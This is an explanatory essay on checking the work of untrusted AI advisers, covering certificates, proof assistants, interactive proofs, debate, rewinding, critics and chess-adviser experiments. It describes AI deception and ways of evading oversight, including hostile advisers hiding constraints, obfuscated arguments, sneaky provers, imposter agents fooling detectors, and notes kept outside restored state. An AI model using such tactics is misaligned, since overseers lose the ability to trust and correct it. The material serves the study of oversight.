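A formal proof of safety-critical software may hold only under unrealistic assumptions. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes examining collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software that came with a formal proof was guaranteed to work only if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and at exactly the same altitude. He points out that aircraft that flew this predictably wouldn't need collision avoidance.

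So a certificate moves the overseer's work from checking the answer to checking the statement of the problem. This is usually easier, since the list of limits is shorter than the list of possible schedules and the engineer knows more about her pipes than about optimisation. But it is unsafe if the AI also writes the statement, because an adversarial adviser (one trying to get a bad plan adopted) could leave out the corroded pipe and then correctly prove that its plan was the best for the problem as stated. The engineer should write the limits herself, preferably before she sees any plan, and have the crew who dig up the pipes review them.

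### Small checkers for complicated solvers

The engineer had to trust her own arithmetic and her list of limits, but not the AI. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in the late 1980s for ordinary software. Proving that a program is right on every input is usually too hard, and testing it on some inputs doesn't show that it is right on the others, so they proposed checking each answer as the program produces it. Their checker can run the program on other inputs but never examines its code. With high probability, it must accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and reject the answer if it is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem. Otherwise a programmer could use a second solver as the checker, and it might contain the same mistake.

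A *certifying algorithm* makes the solver do more of the work, because it has to produce a certificate with every answer. *GraphTrials* (2024) summarises the conditions that Ross McConnell and colleagues set for a good certificate. It should pass only if the answer is right, a program should be able to check it quickly, and there should be a simple proof that passing implies the answer is right. The last condition is for the user, who has to understand why the certificate is enough. With the pumping plan, that proof is adding up the limits. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues even suggested that every algorithm should be certifying.

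The developers of LEDA, a software library begun in 1989, adopted the method after one of their early programs gave wrong answers. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019), the program was supposed to decide whether a network is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing, but it answered "no" for some planar networks. Around 1995, the developers began rewriting the library so that each answer came with a certificate. The new program supplies a layout without crossings when it answers "yes", and when it answers "no" it points to a part of the network with one of two patterns that can't be drawn without crossings, such as three houses each connected to the same three utilities. By 2010, users had found no errors in the library's graph algorithms for several years.

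The developers had written a checker for each kind of certificate, and thought these checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were right. One of them checked answers to a problem like forming as many two-person crews as possible from a list of pairs who can work together. The solver takes 330 lines of code, and explaining it and proving it correct takes more than 20 pages, while the checker fits on one page. But when researchers tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never confirmed that the crews in the answer came from the list, which the developers had apparently taken for granted. It could have accepted a crew of two people who couldn't work together.

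The researchers fixed the flaw and proved several checkers correct, although they verified translations into other languages, not the original code. They judged that proving the crew-forming solver correct would have taken years. A small checker can contain a mistake, but people have a realistic chance of finding it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) promises a user whose checker accepts an answer "complete confidence" that no bug has compromised it. Even with a verified checker, that promise covers bugs in the solver but not pipes missing from the model.

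### Checking with coin tosses

An overseer can check some answers with random tests, without any certificate. A standard example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Much of scientific computing, including the training of neural networks, consists of such multiplications. For two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result.

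Suppose the AI claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The checker does the following:

1. Toss a coin *n* times to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*, and reject *C* if the two final lists differ.

Each of these steps multiplies a grid by a single list, so a round takes only about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is right, the lists always match. Now suppose *C* has a mistake. *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI writes 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), both calculations produce (19, 43) and the checker misses the mistake. If they give *r* = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from *A* and *B* but (22, 51) from *C*, and rejects *C*. Two of the four possible values of *r* reveal the mistake.

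The chance of catching a wrong product is at least a half. If *C* has a wrong entry, the possible lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position matching that entry's column. Switching from one list to the other changes the discrepancy in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero for both. At least one list in every pair therefore exposes the mistake.

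A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, less than one in a million, of passing 20 rounds with new coin tosses each time. For *n* = 1,000, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work. The rounds are independent because the coin tosses are, whereas two human experts may share a blind spot. The guarantee holds however clever the AI is, as long as it hands over *C* before anyone tosses the coins, because an AI that could predict *r* could choose a mistake that *r* doesn't reveal.

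### What a proof assistant checks

Few claims have a ready-made check like these. A *proof assistant* is more general because it provides a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. The best known include Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Writing such proofs used to be so slow that people rarely did it, but AI is changing that. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

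A proof assistant relies on a small program called the *kernel*, which applies the rules of logic. The tools around it can search for proofs and fill in tedious steps. If a bug in one of these tools produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks an AI's proof in the same way, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is careless or dishonest.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem themselves, because the kernel can't check whether it is the theorem they wanted. They also have to read the definitions it uses. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose an AI represents the water in a tank as a natural number and proves that the level never falls below zero after the town has taken its water. The kernel accepts the proof because no natural number is below zero, so the theorem would also be true of a schedule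 that left the town without water.

The reader also has to look at the *axioms*, the claims that a proof uses without proving them. Lean's users generally accept a few standard ones, but an author can add more, including the claim at issue. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that marks a step as unproved and lets the author carry on. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry", and took this to show that every step was fully verified. The absence of "sorry" rules out one kind of gap, but somebody still has to look for added axioms and read the statements. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but readers can check the formal part themselves by running the files through Lean.

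The kernel could have a bug too. Cook thinks this is very unlikely to matter, because an AI's proof would have to be wrong in a way that happened to exploit an unknown error in the kernel. He considers it far more likely that people are trying to prove the wrong thing. His argument is convincing for honest mistakes, but an adversarial adviser might search for such an error on purpose. To guard against that, an overseer can run the proof through a second, independently written kernel, so that a wrong proof would pass only if both kernels had the same error.

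### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so mathematicians received certified and uncertified work from the same source at once.

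A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two depended on a construction that the error also undermined. The company revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other reports credited outside experts. Lean would normally reject a formal proof with a wrong sign, whereas somebody has to notice the error in an ordinary manuscript.

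Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have not been formalised. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in total, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The failures don't affect whether a result with a valid Lean proof is true, but they matter a good deal for judging unformalised results. If somebody picks the most convincing manuscripts out of thousands of attempts, some may have been chosen because their mistakes are unusually hard to spot.

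Formalising a proof doesn't show whether the result is new or worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. If that is typical, people still have to do most of the work of sorting the collection, even where the proofs are sound.

### When the proof and the explanation differ

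A valid Lean proof may not confirm the written argument that comes with it, though an overseer may assume that it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a faulty proof. The proof relied on the false claim that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the written argument.

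If success means that Lean accepts the proof, a model that finds a faulty step will do better by replacing it than by translating it. Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. The paper claims to control one function using four more derivatives of a second function than of the first (derivatives measure how fast something changes). The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean proof also use different methods to prove another estimate.

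Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Some authors now warn readers about differences between a written proof and its Lean version. The supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that its Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and differs at others.

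Whether this matters depends on what the overseer plans to use. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate is relying on something Lean never checked. Similarly, a certificate for a pumping schedule doesn't verify the AI's accompanying remarks about which pumps are wearing out.

### Tests as partial certificates

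Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected output. A program that passes a thousand tests is right in at least those thousand cases, provided the expected outputs are right. Testing every case is usually impossible. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

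Random tests can still support a limited conclusion. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, it passes *n* tests drawn at random from those inputs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 3,000 and *p* = 1/1,000, this probability is about 5%. An engineer who sees 3,000 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses. But one failure in a thousand may be far too many for a program that controls valves. The calculation also applies only if future inputs resemble the ones she tested.

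Tests are most useful when an older program already does the job. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was written in the language Zig and ported to another language, Rust, in July 2026. A port is supposed to change the code but not the behaviour, so tests for the old version can serve as a specification for the new one. Most of Bun's tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs, so they can run on either version. A port that passes the tests has the behaviour they check for, but it could still differ in ways nobody thought to test, such as how much memory it uses after a month of heavy traffic, and users may depend on those behaviours too.

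Tests can also reject good work. In 2026, OpenAI audited tests from coding benchmarks, sets of programming tasks for measuring AI systems, and found some that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires something the task never mentioned. For example, the company might ask for a program that refuses any schedule that would overfill a tank, while the test checks for the exact words "tank limit exceeded". A program that refuses the schedule with the message "tank too full" does what the company asked but fails the test. An overseer who treats the test result as final would throw away a sound program, and the next attempt might match the wording but get the limit wrong.

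Even so, running a program is a much better test than judging it by its appearance. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared two ways of choosing among tiny programs of four instructions. One ran each candidate on eight examples, and the other used a trained scorer that only looked at features such as which instructions appeared. With 2,048 candidates to choose from, the program chosen by running matched 83% of the examples on average, while the scorer's choice matched about 10%, compared with 8% for a program picked at random. The scorer had done better with 512 candidates. With more candidates, it increasingly picked programs that merely had the features it scored highly. In a larger experiment with more varied programs, its choices stopped improving but didn't get worse.

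This comparison makes tests look more reliable than they are in real software, because the eight examples were also the definition of success. Real software tests cover only part of what people want, and a program selected from thousands of candidates may do only that part well. An AI might also exploit this gap on purpose, which is a separate problem.

### Asking for a program instead of an answer

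*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* proposes asking a powerful but untrusted AI for a "solution-generator", a program that produces answers of one kind, instead of the answer itself. The program should be specialised and easy for people to read and test. The water company, for example, would ask for a program that turns a demand forecast into a pumping schedule, instead of asking for Monday's schedule.

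This gives the engineer much more to check. She can run the program on the last five years of forecasts and compare its schedules with what the company did. She can also read the code and, if it has a special rule for one date in March, ask why. The AI also has to commit to a general method, which makes it harder to aim a bad schedule at a particular week. The post suggests having other AI systems, and people where possible, write the same component independently, then comparing the results. If the versions disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if the systems share the same training data or the same aims.

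The proposal works only if a readable program can be written. An AI might produce excellent schedules because it has learned thousands of small facts about demand and pumps that nobody could turn into a page of code. The company might then have to choose between a program it understands and the best schedules. Readable code can also mislead, as the entries in the Underhanded C Contest do. A commenter on the post adds that the AI could exploit a flaw in whatever program checks the code. The commenter thinks that such measures make harm less likely without ruling it out, and that using several together could be worthwhile.

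According to the same reply, machine-checked proofs may not be very useful, because finding the right specification is among the hardest parts of formal methods and also seems harder than proof-writing to hand over to an unfriendly AI. That seems right, because a kernel can detect a bad proof from the AI, but only a person who knows what the company wants can detect a bad specification.

### How much anyone can prove

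Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They worried that an AI system that predicts text might predict what a malicious superintelligence would write. One defence would be to accept only proofs that a machine can check. They thought this unlikely to work, because people know how to formally verify very few of the things they would want a powerful AI to produce. They also expected any checking mechanism to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person ever sees the output.

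People can now formalise far more than they could in 2023, which partly answers the first objection. Hundreds of pages of new mathematics can come with Lean proofs, and an AI can do much of the tedious work that made verified software expensive. But most of this progress has been on questions that were already exact. Reddy M and Karmakar, who are enthusiastic about formal checking, say that nobody has worked out how to formalise empirical claims such as "this drug target is promising".

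An overseer can also demand proofs for parts of a recommendation. For example, an AI can prove that a pumping schedule keeps every tank within its limits for every pattern of demand on a stated list, even though no one can prove that the schedule is good for the town. If overfilling a tank is the worst thing that could happen, that proof is worth having. Partial proofs help less with a drug, because nobody can state exactly what would make it safe for patients.

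The engineer can also partly address the worry about people seeing the output by having a program check the certificate and pass on only the pump settings, so that she never reads an explanation by the AI. This removes the most obvious way for the AI to persuade her of something false. The settings could still do harm, because they act on real pipes, and the method works only for recommendations that she can use without an explanation.

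A company developing a new drug needs the AI's explanation of its recommendation. A formal proof could show that a dose stays below a toxic level if the liver clears the drug at a certain rate, but it would have to assume that patients' livers do clear it at that rate.

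## Questioning advice that cannot be proved

Nobody can prove to a drug company how quickly patients' livers will clear a new drug, but the company can still question the AI that recommends the drug. An AI can prepare a certificate in advance because it is a fixed text, but in a conversation the overseer chooses each question after hearing the last answer. A dishonest AI therefore has to keep a false story consistent without knowing what it will be asked next. For some claims, a few random questions are enough to expose a lying AI, even one far more intelligent than the questioner.

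### Catching a false count

An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose the water company serves two districts and wants to know how many patterns of demand would bring the pressure too low. Write *x* = 1 if demand in the first district is high and *x* = 0 if it is low, and use *y* in the same way for the second district. The pressure drops too low if demand is high in either district, which the engineer writes as

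*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The formula gives 1 for a pattern that fails and 0 for one that doesn't. Three of the four patterns fail, but the AI claims that only two do. The engineer questions it as follows:

1. She asks for a formula in *x* that counts the failures for each value of *x*. The correct formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 failure for *x* = 0 and 2 for *x* = 1, or 3 in all. To defend its claim, the AI has to send a formula whose two values add up to 2, such as 2*x*.
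2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The AI's formula gives 14. She asks the AI to justify this with a formula for *f*(7, *y*), whose values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 should add up to 14. The correct formula is 7 − 6*y*, but its values add up to only 8, so the AI sends 10 − 6*y*.
3. She picks a random number for *y*, say 5. The AI's formula gives −20. She works out *f*(7, 5) = 7 + 5 − 35 = −23 and rejects the claim.

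A demand of 7 has no meaning here, because the random numbers only test whether the AI's formulas are correct. Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once. If the AI gives a wrong formula and the engineer picks at random from a million numbers, the chance that she picks one where the wrong formula matches the correct one is at most one in a million in each round.

For two districts, it is quicker to check all four patterns. For 40 districts there are about a trillion patterns, but the engineer needs only 40 rounds and one calculation with her formula. The AI still has to do the adding up. (A realistic rule would give curves, which can cross a few more times than lines.)

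This method can confirm that *no* pattern of demand causes a failure, because that is the same as claiming that the number of patterns that cause one is zero. It can also confirm that a very large Sudoku has exactly one solution, which no known kind of short written proof can always do. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

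### Debate

The engineer could finish her test because she had a formula, but there is no formula for deciding whether a letter is a complaint about low pressure, so somebody has to read it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement as an *oracle*, this branch of computer science's term for a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. A database such as the web can also be an oracle. The paper cites a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

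Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this in 2018, which is to add a second AI that argues with the first. Suppose the company has 1,024 letters from customers and wants to know how many are about low pressure. One misread letter changes the count, so an engineer with a single untrusted AI would have to read them all. With two AIs, she can do this:

1. Each AI gives a total. One says 312 and the other says 290.
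2. Each gives separate totals for the first 512 letters and the last 512. These have to add up to its overall total, so the AIs must disagree about at least one half.
3. They split a half they disagree about in the same way, and carry on until they disagree about a single letter. This takes ten splits.
4. The engineer reads that letter, and the AI that was wrong about it loses.

An AI that has counted correctly is right about every part, so it wins whatever the other AI says. The engineer reads only one letter and doesn't have to know in advance which AI to trust.

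Christiano points out in *Advisor games* that the same narrowing works when two advisers disagree about what a computer program would output. They can subdivide the calculation until they disagree about one elementary step. But he regards this as a flaw in his proposal, in which a friendly and an adversarial adviser each try to convince a human judge. If the friendly adviser uses a program to diagnose patients, narrowing shows that it ran the program correctly, but the judge still has to trust the program. He suggests several changes to the rules, such as keeping the judge from knowing which program the friendly adviser uses, but finds none of them very satisfactory.

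According to Chen and colleagues, debate also assumes that both AIs have an incentive to argue properly, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. If both AIs say 312 when the correct answer is 290, there is no disagreement to narrow. Irving and his co-authors hoped that training would produce a truthful debater because lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but they acknowledged that this might not hold in every case.

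### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a 2000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1000-digit primes. It argues that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Its opponent can quickly tell that the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But to win by narrowing down the error, the opponent has to say which half contains a divisor, then which half of that half, and so on more than 3,000 times. It can't factor a number that large, so it has to guess. One wrong guess takes the debate to a step that is true, and the dishonest AI wins, even if it doesn't know where the error is either.

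Here the judge could run the fast test herself, but a long argument that a drug is safe rarely comes with such a test. If one step in a hundred is wrong and the opponent doesn't know which, a guess has a 1% chance of finding it. The opponent's failure to find a flaw therefore doesn't show the judge whether the argument is sound, because the opponent would also fail if it were. If she sided with an opponent who claimed there was a mistake but couldn't locate it, any sound argument would lose.

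Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. It doesn't arise in the original theory, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the honest one can always find the factor. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal, *prover–estimator debate*, as an answer to the problem. One AI breaks its argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so the second AI no longer has to locate the error. But the guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

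### Questioning one AI from saved copies

Chen and colleagues remove the need for the second AI by restricting the kind of question asked. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same even when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the company asks only whether most of its letters are about low pressure, and the result would stay the same even if 10% of them were misreported. If the AI reports the wrong result, it must have misreported more than 10% of the letters. An engineer who reads 30 letters at random then has about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported letter. An ordinary interactive proof can confirm that the result follows from the AI's list.

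This works only if the AI settles its list before it learns which letters she will read. Otherwise it could answer truthfully about those and lie about the rest. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the fact that an operator can save an AI's state and restore it later. The engineer saves the AI's state after it has settled its list, asks about one letter, restores the state and asks about another. The AI has no memory of the earlier question, so its answers can't depend on that question. It can do no better than if it had written down the whole list at the start.

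Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels, and the computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. For the largest computation, which used 67 million sets, the verifier consulted the classifier only about 80 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong answer. The verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation, although that ratio would shrink if each judgement took longer, as a human's would.

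The experiment shows that the method runs, but the task didn't require it. Guan and colleagues say that a verifier could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about 80 sets of pixels. The method is for computations that do more with the answers than take a majority vote, or that choose later questions based on earlier ones. Guan and colleagues also picked images for which the vote was robust, and didn't count the resources needed to save and restore the AI. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere the operator doesn't restore, so an AI with access to the internet or a shared file could defeat it.

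Robustness is also a poor fit for many questions about safety. If any one of a contract's 1,000 clauses could ruin the company, a single wrong judgement changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. With five people per clause, three wrong judgements about the same clause are still enough to change the result, and they make up only 0.06% of the 5,000 judgements. Finding such a small fraction reliably would take thousands of random checks, so reading the contract would be quicker. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proposes another construction that assumes neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation.

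### AI critics

Most advice isn't precise enough for any of these guarantees, but an overseer can still ask a second AI to criticise it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a way to measure whether this helps. The experimenters take a real answer and plant a flaw in it, so they know what there is to find. They then show each participant either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI's criticisms, and see who finds the flaw.

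Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people find flaws in summaries of texts. Some summaries came from an AI, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately introduced a subtle flaw. Participants who saw the criticisms found more flaws in all three kinds. In 2023, Leike called the effect fairly subtle and noted that the planted flaws may have been too easy to find. A member of his audience added that an AI critic might recognise signs of tampering without finding the flaw itself. The result would then be little evidence that such criticisms help people find flaws an AI adviser introduced itself.

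The critic also gets harder to check as the work gets more complicated. Showing that a large program has a bug may take a test so intricate that the overseer needs another AI to check the test. Leike imagines a hierarchy in which people and a trusted assistant can check a slightly better assistant, which then helps them check the next one. He thinks the hard part is knowing when to trust the assistant, because an AI might recognise a task that its overseers can't check and do that task however it liked.

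### Training an AI to write answers that others can check

Developers can also train the adviser to be easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school-level maths problems, using *prover–verifier training*, in which a large model writes solutions and a much smaller one judges them. The large model earns a reward when the small model accepts its solution, but the solution must be correct when it plays a helpful prover and wrong when it plays a sneaky one. The small model learns from both to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the sneaky prover then has to write more convincing wrong solutions.

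After several rounds, the small model was harder to fool. People with only a short time to check the solutions also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on, although no person had taken part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work. A prover trained to give checkable solutions was also somewhat less accurate than one trained only to give correct answers.

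The same training that makes honest answers clearer also produces a prover that writes convincing wrong ones, so a reader can't tell from an answer's clarity which prover wrote it. The researchers could reward the right behaviour because they used maths problems with known answers. To do the same for drug designs, they would first need to know which designs were good.

Chen and colleagues mention a related but stricter idea, *self-proving models*, which learn to answer a question and then convince a verifier through an interactive proof. These models keep the mathematical guarantee, but only for questions that already have such a proof.

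### How much judges gain from help

The first debate experiment used the six-pixel classifier that Guan and colleagues later borrowed as their oracle. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified about 59% of digits. Irving and his co-authors then had two AIs take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the AIs chose the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 89%.

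Experiments with people have mostly used reading comprehension. The judge has to answer a question about a long story without reading it, and advisers who have read the story argue for different answers. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared two human debaters with a single human adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the single consultations. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models, which could quote passages that a program confirmed were in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without help. When the judges were weaker language models, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

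These are large gains, but the judges' ignorance was artificial. They could have answered the questions by reading the story, so one confirmed quotation was often enough to decide the answer. Someone overseeing a capable AI is more like a judge who has all the information but lacks the skill to use it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested tasks of that kind in 2024, with language models as judges. Debate only sometimes beat letting the judge answer alone.

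Unaided judges can also get worse as the AI improves. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming. All these results come from models that are at least two years old, and models have since become much better at both debating and deceiving.

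### Examining the human

A judge may accept an AI's explanation without understanding it. Stuart Armstrong's *True understanding comes from passing exams* proposes rewarding the AI only if the judge can afterwards answer questions they haven't seen before. The test is meant to guard against answers that are too technical to use and answers that are true but misleading, such as a promise that a strategy will reduce cancer when it would do so only because everyone would be dead.

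In Armstrong's design, one AI studies the evidence and explains it to a person, who may then be tested with a yes-or-no question drawn at random from a list too long to memorise. The original questions may be incomprehensible, so a second AI rewrites the chosen one in plain terms. The second AI doesn't know the answer or what the person and the first AI discussed, so it can't give hints. Every question also appears on the list in its opposite form, so the first AI can't just tell the person to say yes. The test takes place only occasionally and without warning, but the first AI has to prepare the person for it every time.

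For a pumping schedule, a question might be "If pump four fails on Tuesday night, will the north tank stay above half full?" The answers could be checked against a computer model of the pipes. An engineer who gets 20 such questions right has almost certainly learned something, since the chance of guessing all 20 correctly is less than one in a million.

She might pass the test without understanding anything. A commenter pointed out that the first AI could have her memorise a string of images, as people do with packs of cards, and the second AI could then translate a question about proteins into "Is the third object a warm colour?" Armstrong replied that the trick is brittle, because both AIs have to know the exact sequence, and that making them less certain about each other might break it, but he didn't claim to have ruled it out. Another commenter found it hard to think of a subject with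 a huge supply of exact questions that are incomprehensible at first but can be put in plain terms.

The exam also measures understanding only of what its questions cover. If nobody wrote a question about corroded mains, an engineer could get every answer right and still approve a schedule that bursts one.

### Chess advice from an adviser who may want you to lose

Chess is a simpler version of the overseer's situation, because chess programs play far better than any person and the result of a game is always clear. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an adviser that either tries to help them win or tries to make them lose. The player knows how likely each kind of adviser is, but not which one they have. A harmful adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always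 ignoring it, so the player gains only by telling good advice from bad.

Developers would train four AIs: the player, the friendly adviser, the hostile adviser and an opponent that knows nothing about advisers. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested one. This would show when the advice made a difference. The most informative result would be the lowest chance of the adviser being friendly at which the player still listens. Listening at a 25% chance would be a better result than ignoring all advice below 40%.

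Sometimes it makes sense to blindly follow an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only the adviser knows which. If the adviser has a 20% chance of being friendly, a player who follows it wins 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Miller and colleagues want to avoid such cases because they don't test how well a player can judge advice. A player in a hopeless position has the same reason to gamble on the adviser.

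A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, or the player will stop listening. It needs moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, so it has to know how people judge moves. The friendly adviser needs that knowledge too, because the best move often looks strange and the hostile adviser can say anything the friendly one can. Miller and colleagues proposed this design for others to build and reported no results.

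*Deception Chess* describes a similar game played by volunteers, with people as the advisers. The player, Alex, had three advisers who were somewhat better at chess than he was. One was honest, and the other two were trying to make him lose to a fairly weak computer. Alex won, and could tell that he was playing better than he would have alone. He paid more attention to the moves than to who had suggested them. When asked who the honest adviser was, he gave a 70% probability to one of the liars.

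That liar had given good advice to earn Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed first. He once invented a danger to the queen to steer Alex away from a strong-looking move, and later analysis showed that the danger was real. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that would have simplified the game into a win, but the others rejected it because it looked suspicious. This false rejection happened because the honest adviser said what he thought without considering how it would look.

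In a second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost. He was short of time and confused by chess notation, and he made a capture that the honest adviser insisted was a horrible blunder. Yet he was sure that one of his advisers was lying, and he later guessed the other liar correctly. The player in the first game had misjudged his advisers and won. Two games can't show how often such mismatches occur, but spotting a liar and recognising good advice are clearly separate skills. The advisers in the second game struggled to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can use as easily as an honest adviser.

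### A larger experiment with AI players

*GAMBIT*, a benchmark from 2026, has no human player but far more data. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro choose each chess move together by discussion and vote. An engine supplied four candidate moves of different quality, and in some games one agent was an imposter that argued for a weak move. An automatic search improved the imposters' tactics over many rounds to do more damage and evade detection.

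Four honest agents finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns, or about two pawns. The best imposters turned this into a disadvantage of nearly three. An honest but weak player in the imposter's place did much less harm. Le Mercier and colleagues also tried telling the agents that one of them might be an imposter:

| Median final position, in centipawns | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
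| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Best imposter | −284.5 | +145 |

When there was no imposter, the warning made honest agents accuse one another, and some concluded that they must be the imposter themselves. Le Mercier and colleagues advise against such warnings, but their value seems to depend on how likely an imposter is. The warning led to a loss of about 150 centipawns when everyone was honest and prevented a loss of about 430 when the best imposter was present, so it would help on average if the chance of an imposter were above roughly one in four. With only 20 games per condition, this threshold is very rough.

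The same model, Gemini, also did poorly as an outside judge that read complete discussions and had to say who was lying. It missed 61% of the imposters, and about 30% of its accusations were wrong. It tended to assume that an agent arguing sensibly for a plausible move was honest, and the imposters exploited this.

A small separate detector, trained on labelled examples of earlier imposters, did better. It flagged the best imposters on only about a third of their turns, but one detection per game was enough when the system silently removed the flagged agent. The median returned to +262, and the detector removed only one honest agent across those games. When the system instead showed the agents the detector's scores, the median reached only about +30 because the agents misread the scores. Some took a score of zero as proof that a teammate was a good chess player.

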